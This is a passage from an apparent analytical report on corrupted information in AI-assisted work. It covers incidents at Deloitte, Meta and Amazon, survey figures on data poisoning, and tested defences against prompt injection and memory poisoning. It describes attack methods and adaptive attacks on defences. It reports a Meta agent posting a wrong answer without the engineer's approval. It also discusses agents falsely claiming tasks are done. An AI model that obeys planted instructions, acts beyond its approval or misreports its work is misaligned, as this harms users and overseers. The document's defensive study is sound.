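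On 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report, a journalist enquired about four suspicious references. Deloitte then reviewed the whole document and found more. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, count more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes deleted in the corrected version, which also omits an invented quotation from a court judgment. According to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), an Australian Greens party press release about a Senate hearing, finance officials admitted that they had learned of the errors from the media. Deloitte refunded A$97,587, about 22% of the price, and apologised to the head of the employment department on 14 October.

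Deloitte maintains that its corrections don't affect the findings or recommendations. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible if the errors entered during formatting, after the analysis. A reader of the July version couldn't have known this, because a footnote to a non-existent article may have replaced a real source, or there may never have been one. The department had bought an independent assurance review, and the value of such a review depends on whether people can trust it.

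Such cases are also difficult to count because organisations may not disclose their use of AI at first. Deloitte's original report did not mention the use of a generative AI system, though the revised version did. West Midlands Police acknowledged using Copilot only after an inspector and two parliamentary hearings had asked about its sources. Without these disclosures, both documents would have been recorded as ordinary careless work.

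### Wrong advice on an internal forum

In March 2026 an in-house agent at Meta posted a false answer on an internal forum. An employee had posted a technical question there, and an engineer asked the agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer without the engineer's approval. The Information reported the incident in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, based on internal messages and an incident report.

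A second employee then acted on the answer, which was wrong. For almost two hours, employees had unauthorised access to company and user data, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that the company had no evidence that anybody exploited the access.

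The agent gave a wrong answer and posted it to the forum without the engineer's approval. The second mistake did more to spread the harm, because anybody could then use the answer. If only the engineer had seen it, one person with some context could have questioned it before it was posted. The engineer might still have missed the error, but would have chosen whether to post the answer.

The Meta incident can count as a failure of either integrity or confidentiality, as can the email that makes an agent forward a private message. Meta's security staff would presumably report the incident in a survey about data leaks and might report it in one about inaccurate AI output, but they would probably leave it out of a survey about attacks.

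### An outdated wiki

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week, one of which locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. Amazon says that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools, and that in that incident an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It doesn't say which incident this was. The company has since updated its internal guidance.

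This case resembles that of the purchasing assistant that retrieves last year's policy, and integrity labels would probably not have caught it either. The word "inferred" leaves some doubt about the cause, though. If the wiki stated the bad advice outright, an engineer reading it directly could have made the same mistake, and the AI tool only made the page quicker to find. If the tool combined an old page with its own guess, the page's age is only part of the explanation. A person who opens a wiki page may also see when it was last edited, or notice that it refers to a system that no longer exists, and a summary can easily omit both clues.

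Amazon says that its systems let one engineer's mistake have a broader effect than it should have had, and that the cause was "unrelated to AI". It sells AI services, so it has a reason to prefer this description. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, summarises reports by Financial Times and CNBC journalists who saw internal documents, which give a different impression. According to the Financial Times, a document for the review meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting. CNBC quotes a senior vice president's note that safeguards for generative AI weren't yet fully established. Amazon replies that the Financial Times has corrected some of its initial claims, and denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools.

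The accounts agree more about the single case than about the pattern. The detail about the wiki seems reliable, since it is embarrassing and Amazon had no obvious reason to invent it. It is still unclear whether AI tools contributed to the earlier incidents.

### Why the cases give no rate

The time it took for the errors to come to light differed enormously.

| Organisation | What exposed the error | How long it took |
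|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | An academic reader, then a journalist's enquiry | Seven weeks from the report's date |
| West Midlands Police | A newspaper that asked the Dutch police | About six weeks from the letter of 10 October |
| Meta | Staff had access to data they weren't cleared to see | Almost two hours of unauthorised access |
| Amazon | A fault on the retail website | Not published, but the week's longest outage lasted six hours |

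People noticed the two technical errors quickly because they broke something. The two written errors broke nothing, and came to light because the documents reached outsiders, including someone with independent knowledge and a reason to complain. A memo that wrongly ranks Birch above Alder stays inside the firm, so no such outsider sees it.

An error becomes a known case only if somebody notices it, traces it to a false record or a model, and reports it, and the report then gets out of the organisation. Suppose that people notice one in five of the errors that change a decision and trace half of those to their source, and that one in ten of the traced errors becomes public. Of 1,000 errors, 10 would become public cases (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1). These rates are invented, and the result changes in proportion to each of them, so nobody can estimate the total number of errors from the public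 cases.

The missing cases also distort the picture of which errors are typical. Here is another invented example:

| | Errors that break something | Errors that only mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number in a year | 100 | 10,000 |
| Share that become public | 10% | 0.01% |
| Public cases | 10 | 1 |

In this example, errors that break things are a hundred times rarer than other errors, but a reader of the public cases would conclude that they are ten times as common.

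Some biases inflate the number of reported AI incidents. Journalists are interested in AI, so an ordinary mistake can become an AI story. Cooke complained that some reporting on the police case had conflated separate pieces of evidence, and most of the inaccuracies on Cooke's list seem to be exaggerations or misunderstandings by people. Repeated coverage can also make one incident look like several. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* repeats The Verge, which credits The Information, and all three describe the same two-hour incident.

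Public incident databases have the same problems because they depend largely on the press. The AI Incident Database (2026) entry on the Meta case, for example, is based on The Verge's article and lists the parties as "alleged". This is a sensible way to record what people have reported, but the list could grow because there are more incidents, more journalists or more editors.

Incident databases can also introduce errors. *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, states that over 50 companies were involved, but Microsoft had found 31 companies and 50 prompts. The entry carries a note that AI generated the text, and the number of prompts seems to have been mistaken for the number of companies. Anyone adding up the monitor's entries would have counted 19 companies too many from this one, and nothing in the entry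 looks wrong.

Calculating an error rate requires a count of the decisions that could have gone wrong, as well as a complete list of errors. Suppose one of Amazon's four incidents involved AI tools. That 25% share would count in the tools' favour if engineers used them for 80% of their changes that week, but heavily against them if the figure was 5%. With only four incidents, chance could explain either result. Adoption figures don't provide the number of decisions at risk. Roytburg cites research by Anthropic which found that AI was automating about 33% of tasks in software and mathematics in early 2026, against 94% that it could in theory handle. Neither percentage measures how many decisions relied on a retrieved file.

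### The 26% figure

IO, a company formerly called ISMS.online, claimed in a September 2025 press release that one in four organisations (26%) had fallen victim to AI data poisoning. For the survey behind this figure, the market research firm Censuswide polled 3,001 people who work in information security, 2,000 in the UK and 1,001 in the US, according to ISMS.online's *The state of information security report 2025* (2025).

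The sample is large, and a random one of that size would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points either way. The definition of data poisoning is a bigger problem for the figure than sampling error. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* defines it as interference with a model's training data to change the model's behaviour, which excludes false documents in a store that a model searches and notes planted in an agent's memory. The 26% is therefore not evidence about corrupted internal documents, unless the respondents misunderstood the question.

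Some respondents who reported a data poisoning attack probably counted bad data, a suspicious file or a prompt injection. Most organisations that use a language model buy access to one that another company trained. They have never seen its training data, so their security officers could hardly know whether anyone had tampered with it. An attacked firm might also notice nothing, because in the 2025 experiment with 250 planted training documents, the models behaved normally until a rare trigger phrase appeared. Some organisations do train or adjust their own models, and a few of them may have caught an attack, but it is unlikely that a quarter of all respondents' organisations had both suffered one and found it.

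A short calculation shows how little such an answer pins down. Let $p$ be the true share of organisations that suffered an attack, $s$ the share of those whose respondent answers yes, and $f$ the share of the others whose respondent answers yes by mistake. The survey then reports

$$r = p \times s + (1 - p) \times f$$

| True share attacked ($p$) | Attacked and answer yes ($s$) | Not attacked but answer yes ($f$) | Survey result ($r$) |
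|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 25% | 26% |
| 26% | 100% | 0% | 26% |
| 60% | 40% | 5% | 26% |

The press release in effect assumes the middle row, in which every victim knows and nobody is mistaken. For attacks on training data, the top row, in which attacks are rare and respondents apply the term loosely, seems more plausible than the bottom one. For false records in general, where most victims don't know, something like the bottom row is conceivable. The survey can't distinguish between the rows, and a larger sample wouldn't help.

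IO also has a commercial interest. It describes itself as a platform for "scaling information security and privacy compliance" (IO, 2025), and its market is organisations that feel threatened. This doesn't make the figure false, since Censuswide carried out the polling, but IO paid for the survey and wrote the headline, which presented individual respondents' reports as a fact about organisations.

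Two other results from the same survey are a little more trustworthy because respondents were in a better position to know. Thirty-seven per cent reported that employees used AI tools without permission, and 54% said that their organisation had adopted AI too quickly and was now struggling to scale it back or secure it. Security staff can see some unapproved use in network records but will miss use on personal phones, so 37% may well be too low. Unapproved use also affects incident counts, because an organisation can't trace an error to a tool that it doesn't know about. West Midlands Police's leadership, for example, didn't know that its staff had used Copilot.

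Vendors' counts are therefore better treated as leads. Microsoft's post gives a security team a specific pattern to search for in its own mail. The 26% figure gives the team only a reason to ask whether the organisation trains models at all.

An organisation can measure its own rate more directly by tracing a random sample of past decisions back to the original evidence. The valve firm would take the delivery notes out of the warehouse and recalculate the scores behind, say, 300 awards. If 1% of all awards were spoiled, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 5% ($0.99^{300}$), so a clean result would be decent evidence that the true share is lower. At an hour per award, the audit would take one person about eight weeks. That is a lot of work for a firm with no particular cause for suspicion, which is probably part of the reason the available figures come from journalists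 and companies with something to sell.

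## Tests of technical protections

An audit finds decisions spoiled by bad information after the firm has made them, but researchers have built software to prevent some of them. Different systems track where text came from, screen search results, limit what an agent's notes can justify, or hold changes until they have been checked. They have worked best so far against planted instructions. They protect much less well against ordinary wrong information, and some leave many tasks unfinished.

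### Tracking trust through an agent

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, turns the theory of labels into working software. In the purchasing example it would work like this:

1. The software labels everything a tool returns as trusted or untrusted.
2. If a result is less trusted than the conversation so far, the software stores it and shows the assistant only a name for it.
3. When the assistant needs something from the hidden bid, it sends a question to a second model that has no tools. The software hides that answer too.
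4. The assistant may open a hidden item, but its context then becomes untrusted.
5. Before any tool runs, the software applies the usual label check.

Hidden items stay out of the conversation, so the assistant can still forward an outside email or act on other matters afterwards. Plain label tracking would block these actions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday jobs in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) accounts. It has 97 user tasks and 36 goals that attackers pursue through indirect prompt injection. After removing misjudged cases by hand, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an unprotected agent. With FIDES, 21 attacks succeeded when the rule checks were off and none when they were on.

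Two choices in the test weaken the result of zero successful attacks. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a firm has no list of the fields attackers will use. They also didn't count attacks that altered text but not the agent's actions, such as a hidden line in Birch's bid that makes the second model praise Birch. They acknowledge that an email could make that model return an empty summary.

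The protection was expensive in completed tasks:

| Tasks completed, no attack (GPT-4o) | No protection | Plain label checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Average task completion across the four environments fell from 84% to 50%. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest, which seems generous for this model. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handled the hidden items better and completed 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES. Some of the loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid.

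Hiding information can also cause errors. In one banking task, the user wanted a new password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The agent could see amounts and dates, but the descriptions were hidden. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. The agent broke no rule, because it had used only trusted data.

In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, one model writes the plan as a program without reading untrusted data. A second model reads that data and returns only values. An interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the tags at every tool call. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, against 84% for an unprotected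 agent, and used about 2.8 times as much text. No attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that CaMeL did much worse in a test on the banking tasks alone, where switching on its rule checks halved the number of tasks it completed. They also found gaps in its tracking. CaMeL raises a variable's secrecy label only when the program changes that variable. If a program leaves a flag unchanged exactly when an account balance is high, the unchanged flag reveals the high balance but is still labelled public.

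Garby and colleagues built an agent in a small programming language and proved by machine that labels in this language follow the data everywhere. The agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without rule checks, and only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. These results are encouraging, but they come from one set of tasks, tested by the system's own designers.

### When the attacker knows the defence

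AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, so a defence can do well on them and still fail against an attacker who studies that defence. Narisetty and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences that train the model or scan its text. Almost no successful attacks were originally reported for most of these defences, but most then failed more than 90% of the time. Attackers also benefit from repeated attempts. Against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with a hundred.

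Narisetty and colleagues then attacked Progent, which limits the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use. A language model writes these limits and updates them as results arrive. The researchers tried to get this model to permit a harmful action by describing it as a routine, already authorised step. They ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, through part of AgentDojo three times.

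| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adapted attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adapted attack did no better than the standard one. The politer wording may have made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure could be due to a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Protected runs needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for a company that builds agent security tools, and they describe their results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed.

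The researchers did not test FIDES or CaMeL, which enforce rules outside the model. Such rules are probably harder to defeat than text scanners, because persuading the model is not enough to get a forbidden request through. An attacker could still succeed using only permitted actions, but the researchers have not yet tried this.

### Screening retrieved documents

Label tracking can keep Birch's bid from triggering a payment, but a question about Birch still needs an answer from whatever the search returns. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, describe a filter that sits between the search and the model and can apply three checks:

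- A different indexing model regroups the retrieved passages into three clusters, and the filter keeps only the largest.
- The filter drops any passage whose opening words nearly repeat the question, as PoisonedRAG's planted texts do.
- A language model answers the question from its own knowledge, then judges each passage alone. The filter drops a passage that strongly contradicts that answer, unless the passage shows evidence of a legitimate update.

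The tests used PoisonedRAG's attack with GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 retrieved passages and 100 questions from each of three collections. The first two checks cut the attack's success from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Correct answers on Natural Questions rose from 33% to 74%, close to the 76% measured without an attack. The two checks take about 12 milliseconds.

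Most of that success comes from the simplest check. The table shows how often attacks on Natural Questions succeeded with different checks switched on.

| Checks switched on | Texts that repeat the question | Texts tuned to the search component | Added time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% | none |
| Repeated question | 4% | about 71% | 0.008 s |
| Clusters and repeated question | 3% | 53% | 0.012 s |
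| Clusters and language model | 11% | 28% | 2.3 s |
| All three | 9% | 28% | 15.2 s |

An attacker can easily avoid the repeated-question check by rewording the question. The search still returned nearly all the reworded texts, and on Natural Questions they succeeded 32% of the time against the two fast checks. Adding the language model cut that to 15% but took another 16 to 19 seconds per question. The repeated-question check might also flag a legitimate FAQ page that opens with the question.

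The filter needs many passages to work. When the search returned only five, the number used in PoisonedRAG's own tests, attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to unreliable clustering with so few passages. The planted texts probably also made up most of the five.

The language model's check is of little use for a firm's internal facts. When Bin Munir and colleagues asked about ten events that happened after the model's training, it declined to judge any of the passages. That was sensible, because it also dropped none of the 50 genuine ones, but a model with no information about Birch's delivery record would also decline. The other two checks would then have to catch a false delivery figure in ordinary prose that doesn't repeat the question.

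RobustRAG, by Xiang and colleagues, limits how much any single passage can affect the final answer. The model answers the question separately from each passage, and the software combines the answers by keeping the words that enough of them share. A planted passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it but can't influence how the model reads the others, which makes it possible to prove a bound on the harm planted passages can do.

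A simplified version with one vote per passage shows how such a bound works. Suppose $n$ of the retrieved passages support the right answer and $r$ support its strongest rival. An attacker who plants $m$ passages can push out at most $m$ correct ones and add $m$ votes for the rival, so the right answer must still win if

$$n - m > r + m, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad n - r > 2m$$

An answer that wins by six votes to one survives two planted passages, but one that wins by two votes to none isn't guaranteed to survive a single planted passage. In the CorruptRAG experiments, the top five passages usually included fewer than three relevant ones, so many ordinary searches would return too few for a guarantee.

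Bin Munir and colleagues re-ran RobustRAG with a simplified way of extracting the shared words. At its best setting, tested on only 30 questions per collection, attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time on Natural Questions and 3.3% on HotpotQA, and 37% and 67% of answers, respectively, were correct. The method needed 31 to 36 model calls per question. Another setting scored 5% correct on HotpotQA in the main test and 53% in the small one. The researchers couldn't explain the gap, so these accuracy figures are uncertain.

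Reading each passage separately works poorly for the valve contract, because the weights, the delivery scores and the price are in three different passages, and no single passage is enough to rank the suppliers. Voting also counts each copy of a figure as a separate vote, so if five saved memos repeat Birch's mistyped 76 and the clerk then corrects the scorecard to 67, the wrong score still wins the vote.

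### Protecting agent memory

SAFE-Mem, by Li and colleagues, lets an agent remember an outsider's claim without treating it as the firm's own policy. It splits each note into single claims and gives every claim a kind. In rising order of influence, the kinds are description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. It also records the strongest kind that the claim's source may establish. A document or email from outside can establish only a description, while the user can establish any kind. The claim then counts as the weaker of the two:

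$$\lambda(c) = \min(\kappa(c), \alpha(c))$$

Here $\kappa(c)$ is the kind of claim $c$ and $\alpha(c)$ is the limit set by its source. If an email from Birch calls Birch an approved vendor, the claim is worded as a rule or a permission, but it counts as a description because it comes from outside. The software includes the claim when the buyer asks what Birch says about itself, but leaves it out before the search ranks anything when the buyer asks which vendors the firm has approved.

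Li and colleagues compared SAFE-Mem with six other defences, including Louck's monitor, on the MPBench attacks. They also measured how often an agent could still recall something the user had asked it to remember.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Louck | SAFE-Mem | Requests remembered: no defence | Louck | SAFE-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 26.7% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 75.9% | 9.6% | 86.3% |
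| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8% | 2.4% | 6.2% | 79.5% | 9.6% | 85.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 71.5% | 2.4% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 78.3% | 2.0% | 83.1% |

Louck's monitor blocked slightly more attacks than SAFE-Mem on three of the models, but the agent then forgot almost everything the user wanted it to keep. SAFE-Mem did not cause this loss. Its accuracy was also up to 15 points higher on LoCoMo, a test of recall over long conversations. Part of this gain may be unrelated to security, because SAFE-Mem gave the model four claims and four passages of original text, while the other defences gave it four facts.

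SAFE-Mem did less well when there was no attacker and a harmless document merely suggested something about the user. The agent avoided stating the suggestion as fact in only 48% to 51% of cases. Every model still did better with SAFE-Mem than with no defence, where the range was 35% to 46%.

The measures above don't help when a note came from a good source that later turned out to be wrong. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for that case. Every piece of memory carries a record of its owner, where the agent may use it, which sources it came from and what it may justify. Each source has a counter that starts at zero and goes up by one when the owner corrects or withdraws the source. A note derived from the source stores the counter's value at the time it was derived.

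In the purchasing example, the assistant writes a memo while the scorecard's counter is at 0. The clerk then corrects 76 to 67, and the counter goes to 1. When a search later returns the memo, the software compares the memo's stored 0 with the current 1 and stops treating the memo as trusted. Nobody has to find every copy of the memo, and restoring an old backup doesn't make it trusted again because the current counters are stored elsewhere.

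Hu and colleagues also treat the model as an untrusted source. Anything it writes can inform an answer but can't justify an external action until the owner approves it. Before a payment, the software checks that the payee traces to a source with enough authority, so a forged invoice or an account number the model invented would fail. They have not implemented the design, so no one knows how often people would have to give approval. A firm would also need to review every tool's settings, since one argument wrongly marked as safe would leave a gap in the protection. Actions taken before a correction remain an open problem, because the counter can't reverse an award that has already gone to Birch.

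### Checking and undoing changes

Comparing versions is an old safeguard that works well for some edits. The software keeps the original file and lists every change the assistant makes. If the buyer asked for one new delivery date and the comparison shows twelve changed lines, something went wrong. In the DELEGATE-52 example, counting the entries in the 200-entry ledger would reveal that ten were missing. Comparison helps less when the assistant rewrites a whole policy, because nearly every line changes and somebody has to judge whether the meaning is still the same.

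*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) adds a delay so that a change can be discarded before it takes effect. The agent runs inside a virtual machine with a monitor at the machine's edge. The agent writes to a temporary copy of the files, and the monitor can hold outgoing network requests. A written policy specifies which sources the operator trusts. The monitor releases changes the policy clearly allows, refuses those it forbids, and holds uncertain ones while the agent continues as if they had gone through. Before a held change becomes irreversible, a language model or a person decides whether to release it, using the record of everything the agent has done since.

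In one example, an outsider's installation guide contains an instruction for a coding agent to add a small script that runs each time somebody saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so the monitor holds the change. When the agent next saves its work, the script runs and tries to send out a secret key, but the policy blocks it. The reviewer discards the script based on this evidence, which a monitor that had to decide immediately would not have had.

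On AgentDojo, Kairos cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. When not under attack, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. When the monitor refused every uncertain change, successful attacks were about as rare, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks. About half of the tasks completed with Kairos therefore depended on the delay and the reviewer. Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and about 1.2 milliseconds to each network request. Hempel and colleagues report that it also kept the best balance of security and completed tasks against an attacker who rewrote the injections to get past it.

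The reviewer reads untrusted text and can be misled. Hempel and colleagues guarantee only that nothing leaves the machine without passing the monitor, not that the reviewer always decides correctly. If the agent needs a reply from outside before it can continue, the monitor must decide at once. They also exclude harm done purely by the agent's written answer, so a biased ranking that a buyer reads and acts on would pass. Delaying a message is also risky because a changed contact or a withdrawn approval can invalidate it while it is in the queue, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*.

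*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) tests a check on what agents report. In its system, MATRIX, an agent can't close a task just by saying it has finished. Each task has a written definition of done, and software outside the model compares it with the evidence the agent supplies. If the evidence is missing, the task stays open. An assistant that falsely claimed to have corrected Birch's score would have to produce the changed entry.

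The tests are small, and Salas wrote the test cases. In one, a local model planned the six steps for taking on a new vendor and reported them all complete, but one lacked the required evidence. In each of three runs, the ordinary workflow accepted the model's report and closed the job, while MATRIX left that step open. In another test, a policy changed halfway through the work. MATRIX had recorded which tasks depended on the old policy and repeated 3 of them over three runs, compared with 18 for a full rerun. Both workflows ended with current results, so the benefit was less work.

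In a third test, Salas took a rule for deciding whether a set of documents was complete enough to act on and applied it to 30 invented cases prepared separately from the rule. The rule initially blocked every case, including the complete ones. A firm that writes such rules for its own forms should therefore expect to rewrite them after trying them on real forms.

### Where to put the checks

Checks cost money, and a firm with several agents in a row has to decide where to put them. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model this choice mathematically. Each agent makes a new error with probability $g$, and a check on its input catches an inherited error with probability $\rho$. If a share $m_t$ of the material reaching an agent is wrong, the share leaving it is

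$$m_{t+1} = g + (1-g)(1-\rho)\,m_t$$

Over a long chain this approaches $g/(g+\rho-g\rho)$. It is the formula for the monthly summaries of Birch's record, with the chance of catching an inherited error replacing the chance of going back to the original records.

Most chains of agents in offices are short. Suppose one agent extracts the bids, another summarises them, a third ranks the suppliers and a fourth sends the award, and each makes a material error 5% of the time. The firm can run only one check.

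| Check | Chance that the award is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 18.5% |
| Before the summary, catching 60% of errors | 16.0% |
| Before the summary, catching every error | 14.3% |
| Before the award, catching 60% of errors | 10.4% |

If a wrong award costs $500, the early check at 60% is worth about $13 per award and the late one about $41. Even a perfect early check is worth less than a mediocre late one, because later agents add errors of their own. This comparison is based on the assumption that old errors are as easy to spot as new ones, which is doubtful. A wrong price is easier to see beside the bid than in a finished ranking, so a late reviewer needs the sources too.

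Anand and Singh also consider a check that uses few resources but shares a faulty tool with the work it checks. The best plan is to use it while the tool seems to be working, then switch to an independent check that uses more resources or, if that would use more than it saves, to no check. Their evidence is proofs and simulations of the same mathematical model, plus a tiny pilot on real language models that tested neither the chain nor the faulty tool. The firm's equivalent is a second assistant that checks the ranking against the same scorecard and so would not catch a mistyped score.

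### Which protection stops which corruption

The table combines test results with what follows from each design. "Partly" means that the protection works only under the stated condition.

| Protection | Planted instruction | Planted falsehood | Model's own error | Stale file | False entry by an authorised author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking trust (FIDES, CaMeL) | Yes, for forbidden actions | Partly, if the rules require trusted values | No | No | No |
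| Screening documents (TRIS, RobustRAG) | Not tested | Partly, if genuine passages outnumber it | No | No | Partly, if separate records contradict it |
| Labelling memory (SAFE-Mem) | Partly, if it poses as policy or preference | Yes, as company policy; no, as a report | Partly, if the model mistakes a claim for policy | No | No |
| Withdrawing sources (ClawMMU, untested) | Yes, for external actions | Yes, for checked values such as payees | Partly, for invented values | Partly, once somebody withdraws it | Partly, once somebody corrects it |
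| Holding changes (Kairos) | Mostly, for actions | Partly, if it causes a suspicious action | Partly, if the reviewer notices | No | No |
| Evidence of completion (MATRIX) | Not tested | No | Partly, for false claims to have finished | Partly, once somebody records the new version | No |
| Comparing versions | Partly, if it causes an unrequested edit | No | Partly, for unrequested edits | No | Shows the edit, not that it is false |

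The last column is the weakest because most of these systems rely on a list of trusted people that includes the clerk. The clerk's 76 passes every label check, as it did in the formal models, so stricter enforcement would not stop it. The same is true if Birch's salesman has stolen the clerk's password.

Screening needs an independent record to compare an entry with, but a firm often records a fact only once. Evidence checks have the same weakness when the scorecard is the evidence. Salas states that if a model accepts the wrong policy, the record can faithfully preserve that wrong judgment.

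Protecting against such an entry requires a source that its author didn't write, as in Clark and Wilson's model. MATRIX's definition of done could apply this principle by requiring a warehouse receipt before a new delivery score counts. This takes somebody's time for every delivery, and it works only for facts that are also recorded elsewhere. A quality score based on an inspector's opinion has no second record, so the firm would need a second inspector.

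## Record-keeping rules and official guidance

Drug makers had to deal with false entries by authorised staff long before language models existed. Nobody can tell whether a tablet contains the right dose by looking at it, so patients and inspectors depend on the factory's records. US law therefore treats a drug as adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, which includes keeping proper records, even if nothing is wrong with the tablets. In effect, this makes integrity the most important security property in the sector.

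The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) covers records kept under current good manufacturing practice (CGMP). It defines data integrity broadly, as the completeness, consistency and accuracy of data, and barely covers secrecy. Records should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, which inspectors shorten to ALCOA. An inspector should be able to see who made a record, read it years later, know that the person made it at the time of the work, find the first version rather than a tidied copy, and trust its content.

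The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) uses the same five words in *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018). Some guides add "complete, consistent, enduring and available" and call the result ALCOA+, but the MHRA expects the same of companies under either name. It cautions that integrity controls don't necessarily guarantee the quality of the data; a laboratory could, for example, keep perfect records of a badly designed test.

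### Audit trails and second-person checks

An audit trail is a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped log from which an inspector can reconstruct who created, changed or deleted a record. FDA wants reviewers to read the logged changes together with the record, much as they would look at crossings-out on paper. If a clerk changed Birch's delivery score from 67 to 76 in a scorecard with an audit trail, the reviewer would see both numbers, the clerk's name and the time. If the clerk had typed 76 instead of 67 at the start, the log would show one ordinary entry.

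Supporting rules stop people from bypassing the log. Employees may not share a login that can alter data. The administrator, who can change the system's files and settings, should not be responsible for the content of the records. Staff may not record results on loose paper and throw it away after copying them into the official notebook.

A second person must also review the original laboratory records. The errors this review can catch depend on what evidence remains. For example, when an analyst counts the bacterial colonies on a dish, the second person reviews the written count, so a miscount could go unnoticed if nobody looks at the dish again.

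FDA also forbids "testing into compliance", which means testing samples until one passes. Laboratories must keep every result, including failures and obvious mistakes, and document a scientific reason for disregarding any of them. Language models make it easy to do the same thing with a recommendation. Suppose a ranking involves some judgement, and the assistant puts Alder first in 80% of runs and Birch in 20%. A buyer who prefers Birch and asks up to five times has a 67% chance of getting a memo that recommends it (1 − 0.8⁵). If the firm saves only the last memo, the file will look as if the buyer asked once.

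There is little evidence about how well these rules work. The FDA wrote in 2018 that its inspectors were finding more and more integrity violations, which could mean that records were getting worse or that inspectors were looking harder. Decades of strict rules had not ended the problem. Regulators also don't expect companies to check everything. The MHRA doesn't ask for routine forensic checking, and it ties the effort to how much a piece of data influences decisions. A purchasing department that applied the same test would spend far more time on the supplier scorecard than on its meeting notes.

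### Entering, approving and reconciling a figure

Accounting adopted similar rules in response to fraud. After the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers of listed companies to report every year on whether their controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. The usual controls separate duties, as in Clark and Wilson's model. One employee enters an invoice, another approves the payment, and a third compares the company's cash ledger with the bank statement at the end of the month.

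The comparison, called reconciliation, is the part that a supplier scorecard lacks. The bank writes its statement without looking at the company's ledger, so a wrong entry leaves a difference between the two. Bookkeepers can even guess the cause from the size of the difference. If someone swaps two neighbouring digits $a$ and $b$, the error is

$$(10a + b) - (10b + a) = 9(a - b)$$

or that number times a power of ten, so a difference that divides by nine suggests swapped digits. Birch's 76 in place of 67 is off by exactly nine, but nobody would notice, because the firm has no second total to subtract it from.

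Reconciling every month also limits how long an error lasts. The false record that cost $60,000 in the earlier example went unnoticed for 60 days. If a monthly comparison reliably caught such errors, they would last about 15 days on average and cost about $15,000.

Auditors look for weaknesses that leave a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to investors, would not be caught in time. They don't aim for error-free books. This standard is more workable than Schneier's broad definition of a breach.

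Separation of duties fails when one person can direct all the others. WorldCom's internal auditors found in 2002 that senior finance staff had ordered entries that booked about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments. A firm could recreate this weakness by letting one language model both draft and approve an entry.

### A model-written memo under the ALCOA principles

Suppose the purchasing firm applies the drug makers' standard to the assistant's memo. In the memo, the assistant ranks Birch first with 82.2 points and calls its delivery score of 76 acceptable.

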